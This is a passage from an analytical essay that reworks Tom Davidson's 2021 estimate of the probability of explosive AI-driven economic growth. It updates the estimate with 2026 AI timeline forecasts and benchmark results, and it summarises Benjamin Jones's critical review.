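Davidson doesn't use these extrapolations as his overall probability, and would trust them only if AI could replace human workers. A curve fitted to past output can't show when AI will be able to do that, so estimating the chance of such AI requires other evidence.

### Davidson's calculation

In 2021 Davidson estimated the chance that GWP per person would grow by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. This is much more demanding than a single year of 30% growth. After ten such years, people would be about 14 times as rich on average.

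| Step | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| People develop AI that can do any remote job by 2080 | 45% |
| Such AI tends to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| Explosive growth happens without such AI | 2% |

Multiplying 80% by 75% gives a 60% chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives in time. The overall probability is

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28

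which Davidson reports as about 30%.

The 45% is the probability that what Davidson calls a virtual worker will exist by 2080. A virtual worker is AI that can do any task a top-quality human worker could do remotely. The deadline is 2080 rather than 2100 because people would still need time to build enough machines to change the growth rate. Davidson expects this to take years rather than decades, so he considers the deadline cautious.

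Davidson bases the 80% on growth theory. He puts about 80% of his confidence in models where new ideas drive growth, which predict explosive growth once machines can replace people. He raised his estimate from 80% to 90% because several other models also predict this, then lowered it back to 80% because all of the models might fail in an economy so unlike any in the past.

The 75% has much less support, as Davidson says he did very little research on bottlenecks. The 2% covers causes such as radical biotechnology, computer emulations of human brains, or something nobody has thought of. An economist in 1600 would hardly have foreseen the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks 5% to 10% could also be reasonable instead of 2%. At 10%, the overall probability would rise from 28% to 32.5%.

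He also gives an 80% chance that growth will already have passed 5% if a bottleneck prevents an explosion. If there are neither virtual workers nor an explosion from another cause, he gives a 65% chance that growth slows down, mainly because population growth is slowing. Multiplying the probabilities along these branches gives results close to the figures he reports. All growth rates here are per person.

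| Outcome by 2100 | Calculated from the steps | Reported by Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive: above 30% a year for more than 10 years | 28% | 30% |
| Large increase: above 5% for more than 20 years, but no explosion | 7% | 8% |
| Exponential: average growth of 1.5% to 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Slowing: average growth below 1.5% | 40% | 40% |

A slowdown was therefore the likeliest outcome in his view. His reported figures add up to 103% because he rounded them.

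Davidson says that on a different day he might put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He is more confident that it exceeds 10%. Reaching 10% requires only a 30% chance of sufficiently advanced AI and a one-in-three chance that such AI would cause explosive growth.

### A common misreading

Davidson's 30% already allows for a 55% chance that sufficiently advanced AI doesn't arrive in time, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as conditional on such AI being developed. His conditional probability is 60%, which he suspects is too low because he would have picked about 75% if he had estimated it directly instead of in two steps. If the 30% were conditional, the overall probability would be only about 15%.

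In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen. These odds are also easy to misread as the probability of explosive growth once widespread automation has happened. If they thought widespread automation was 80% likely, for example, that conditional probability would be about 63%.

### Where the 45% came from

Growth theory contributed nothing to the 45%. Davidson took a weighted average of three estimates of when AI would be capable enough:

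| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's computing model, with Davidson's adjustments | 50% | 70% |
| A survey of AI researchers | 45% | 15% |
| Davidson's own earlier report | 15% | 15% |

The average is 44%. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her best guess was about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050, 70% by 2080 and 80% by 2100. For 2080, her low estimate was 40% and her high estimate was 90%.

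Davidson stayed closer to the low estimate. He was less convinced than Cotra that AI could learn enough from short tasks, which would make training cheaper, and he thought explosive growth might need more capable AI than she assumed. Using her best guess instead would raise the chance of a virtual worker to 58% and the chance of explosive growth to about 36%.

In the survey, published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. The average chance by 2080 was about 30% or 60%, depending on the question's wording. In an earlier report, Davidson used comparable technological developments in history to estimate a 15% chance of human-level AI by 2080, with a range from 4% to 30%. Relying on that report alone would have lowered his probability of explosive growth to 11%.

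The 45% in the first step is for AI that can do remote work, but the growth models behind the 80% in the second step also assume robots that can replace people in physical work. Davidson thinks virtual workers would probably develop such robots quickly, but he doesn't explain why. If the chance of the robots arriving in time were only 80%, the probability of explosive growth would fall to about 23%.

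### What forecasters expect in 2026

All the evidence behind the 45% is at least five years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the closest recent equivalent, a spring 2026 survey that asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AGI would arrive. In the survey, AGI meant AI that outperforms experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The expert panel's median date was 2050, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026).

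This definition is weaker than Davidson's, which covers every remote task. An AI system that cost five times as much as a person would also meet it, though most employers would have no reason to use it. Even so, a median of 2050 leaves 30 years for AI to become able to do the remaining tasks and for its cost to fall.

Superforecasters were much more doubtful in 2022, when 33 of them gave a median 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2048. They used a different definition, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises for requiring robotics but not the ability to carry out long projects. The two surveys therefore can't show exactly how much opinion has changed.

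Some individual forecasts are far earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, once gave 2027 as his median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. An AI that could do this would be very close to a virtual worker. By February 2025 his median for AGI was 2028.

The AI Futures Project now also forecasts a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's later forecasts explicitly assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out the chance that governments slow it down.

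Forecasts have shifted with the news. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks researchers who have published at least two forecasts under similar definitions. During 2025, several of them moved their forecasts later and only one, Benjamin Todd, moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Shifts of a few years in AI timelines matter little for Davidson's deadline of 2080. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (July 2026) described a dispute within the AI industry between people who think superintelligence might arrive in 2028 and others who think it is still 15 to 25 years away. Even the later dates are more than 25 years before 2080.

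Recent experience is also a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months. But a good record over 18 months is only modest evidence about whether AI will soon do every remote job.

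### How close AI is to a virtual worker

The Remote Labor Index is a fairly direct test of how well AI can do remote work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of them. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still described AI as failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

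A 16-fold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that AI is getting closer to meeting Davidson's definition. AI still falls well short, since the model failed on more than half of the projects. Freelance projects also come with a description of what the client wants, whereas many jobs involve deciding what to do and dealing with other people for months.

Wiblin thinks AI is much worse at messy work, such as running a café, than at clearly specified tasks. AI companies can train a model on thousands of attempts at a programming problem because a computer can check each answer, but no computer can quickly check whether someone has run a café well. Nobody knows how much training on checkable tasks improves a model's performance on other tasks. Wiblin also thinks current models may lack some important ability, such as learning from a few examples in an unfamiliar situation.

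He adds that the growth of computing power may slow around 2030, when AI will already be using a large share of the world's chips. These are good reasons to doubt that virtual workers will arrive by 2030, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they will arrive by 2080, because AI would still have to lack some necessary ability after another half-century of research. A long halt to AI development or a catastrophe could also prevent their arrival by then. Davidson's 45% now looks too low, and a figure between 70% and 90% is easier to defend, though no survey gives an estimate for 2080.

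### The calculation with newer values

The table applies Davidson's formula to several probabilities, keeping his 2% for explosive growth without virtual workers. The results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | If it causes an explosion with probability 10% | 33% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 7% | 11% | 13% |
| 45% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 35% |
| 70% | 8% | 24% | 43% | 53% |
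| 90% | 9% | 30% | 54% | 68% |

Davidson's 2021 estimate is the 28% in the second row. Changing only the chance of AI, to between 70% and 90%, would raise that estimate to between 43% and 54%. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing explosive growth would still put the overall probability below 10%, however quickly AI improved.

Progress in AI has therefore changed what the disagreement is about. In 2021, a person could doubt explosive growth because they doubted that the necessary AI would exist. As the chance of a virtual worker approaches 100%, the overall probability of explosive growth approaches its probability given that such AI exists, which depends on growth theory and bottlenecks. Economists already seem to expect capable AI without explosive growth. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, they gave a 47% chance that 2030 would most resemble a moderate scenario, in which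 AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories, and a 14% chance that it would most resemble the rapid scenario. Yet few of them expected growth above 10% by mid-century.

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth but based her dates on the cost of training it, so readers can easily mistake her estimates for forecasts of explosive growth. If her 80% by 2100 is the chance of sufficiently capable AI, multiplying it by Davidson's probability of explosive growth given such AI puts the chance of explosive growth at about 48%.

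The date of arrival should also affect the conditional probability, which Davidson's calculation treats as fixed. Suppose delays in construction, regulation and robotics meant that explosive growth started 30 years after virtual workers arrived. If they arrived in 2040, it could still start around 2070, but if they arrived in 2080, it would start around 2110, too late to count. Earlier AI therefore raises the probability of explosive growth by 2100 both by making the first step more likely and by leaving more time to overcome the obstacles. It would make less difference if an obstacle were permanent, such as a lasting preference for work done by humans.

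### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the task model by Aghion and colleagues, reviewed Davidson's report. He considered 30% growth very unlikely, though he declined to give a probability.

One of Jones's objections is to Davidson's argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again. Jones replies that if ancient growth was close to zero, the same reasoning would make 300% or even infinite growth plausible. History clearly shows only an increase of about three percentage points. Davidson accepts that the ratio depends heavily on the ancient figure, but points out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss 3% growth. His reply is a reason not to rule out 30% growth in advance, but it doesn't make such growth likely.

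Jones also stresses that 25 years of 30% annual growth would make people roughly 1,000 times as rich, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times as rich as people at subsistence. Davidson answers that much past technological progress supported a larger population rather than higher incomes, and that ten years at 30% would be more like the last century of progress. Jones then concedes that such growth is more plausible for a decade than for a longer period. This matters because Davidson's definition requires only slightly more than a decade.

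Jones also doubts that adding more machines would always add much output, even if machines could do every task. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but a larger fleet wouldn't get passengers to their destinations sooner and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel would require a new invention. This objection challenges the 80% step, because the growth models assume that copying every machine and worker doubles output. Copying works well when there are twice as many customers to serve, but less well when the same people have to find a use for twice as many of the same goods.

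Davidson replies that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, about 100 times average world output per person. If AI let everyone live that way within 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year without any new kinds of product. The example shows that people could want far more than they have now. But not everyone could have the same things, because some of what the rich buy, such as houses in the best locations, is scarce by nature. Jones adds that poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, which AI wouldn't necessarily fix. Davidson thinks a shortage of skilled workers explains much of the gap, and that AI could supply them.

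Jones and Davidson also calculated what would happen if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones found that income would rise by 50%, while Davidson found that output would quadruple. The results differ because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.37 in Jones's calculation and two thirds in Davidson's. Spread over ten years, these gains imply growth of about 4% and 15% a year. Even with Davidson's higher elasticity, AI would therefore have to go well beyond half of all tasks for growth to reach 30% a year.

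Jones thinks displaced workers and business owners would resist such rapid change. Davidson agrees that resistance could cause long delays but doubts that it would block the change everywhere permanently. Erdil and Besiroglu have the same doubt about regulation.

Another reviewer, Anton Korinek, suggested that an economy of AI systems might grow at 30% a year even if the human economy it trades with didn't. That would count as explosive growth only if statisticians included what AI systems produce for each other. Philip Trammell found an error in one of the report's mathematical proofs and supplied a corrected version.

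### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. It goes wrong if someone estimates each step separately and overlooks the causes the steps share.

For example, suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In the easier one, a virtual worker has a 70% chance of arriving by 2080 and, if it arrives, an 80% chance of causing explosive growth. In the harder one, the chances are 20% and 40%. The averages are 45% and 60%, as in Davidson's calculation, and multiplying them gives 27%. The correct answer is 32%, because both chances are higher in the same world.

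Dependence could also work the other way if AI arrives early because remote work turns out to be easy to automate, while physical work remains hard. If the world with a 70% chance of AI had only a 40% chance of explosive growth afterwards, and the world with a 20% chance of AI had an 80% chance, the correct probability would be 22%. It isn't clear which effect is larger, but rapid progress on software and slower progress on robots make the second a real concern.

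Splitting an event into more steps can also bias the estimate downward. People often hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each extra step lowers the product of the probabilities. This may be why Davidson's two-step estimate of 60% was lower than the 75% he would have chosen directly.

### If past growth was not hyperbolic

Davidson's calculation relies on historical data much less than the extrapolations do. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's report, says that Roodman's projection would need replacing if better data showed that growth came in separate modes instead of accelerating smoothly. He says that Hanson's growth modes would be a reasonable substitute and also suggest a dramatic change this century. In a cautious version of Hanson's forecast, output in the next mode doubles every two years, which is growth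 of about 41% a year. Even 20 doublings, more than in any earlier mode, would take only 40 years.

Karnofsky admits that nothing guarantees a regular pattern in the timing or speed of the modes. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on one, because most growth models predict an explosion when machines can do both production and research, whatever happened in ancient times. He thinks the case would be somewhat weaker without a smooth historical acceleration, because the past would no longer provide an example of the same feedback loop.

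He also rejects the view that, because constant growth is so normal, any forecast of a break from it needs extraordinary evidence. Growth has changed enormously before, whether gradually or in jumps, which is a good reason not to put the chance of another change near zero.

In Davidson's calculation, doubts about the historical evidence mainly affect the 80% probability, because his confidence in idea-based models depends partly on how well they explain the distant past. If those doubts lowered that probability to 60%, his overall probability would fall from 28% to 21%. With a 90% chance of virtual workers, the same change would lower the overall probability from 54% to 41%.
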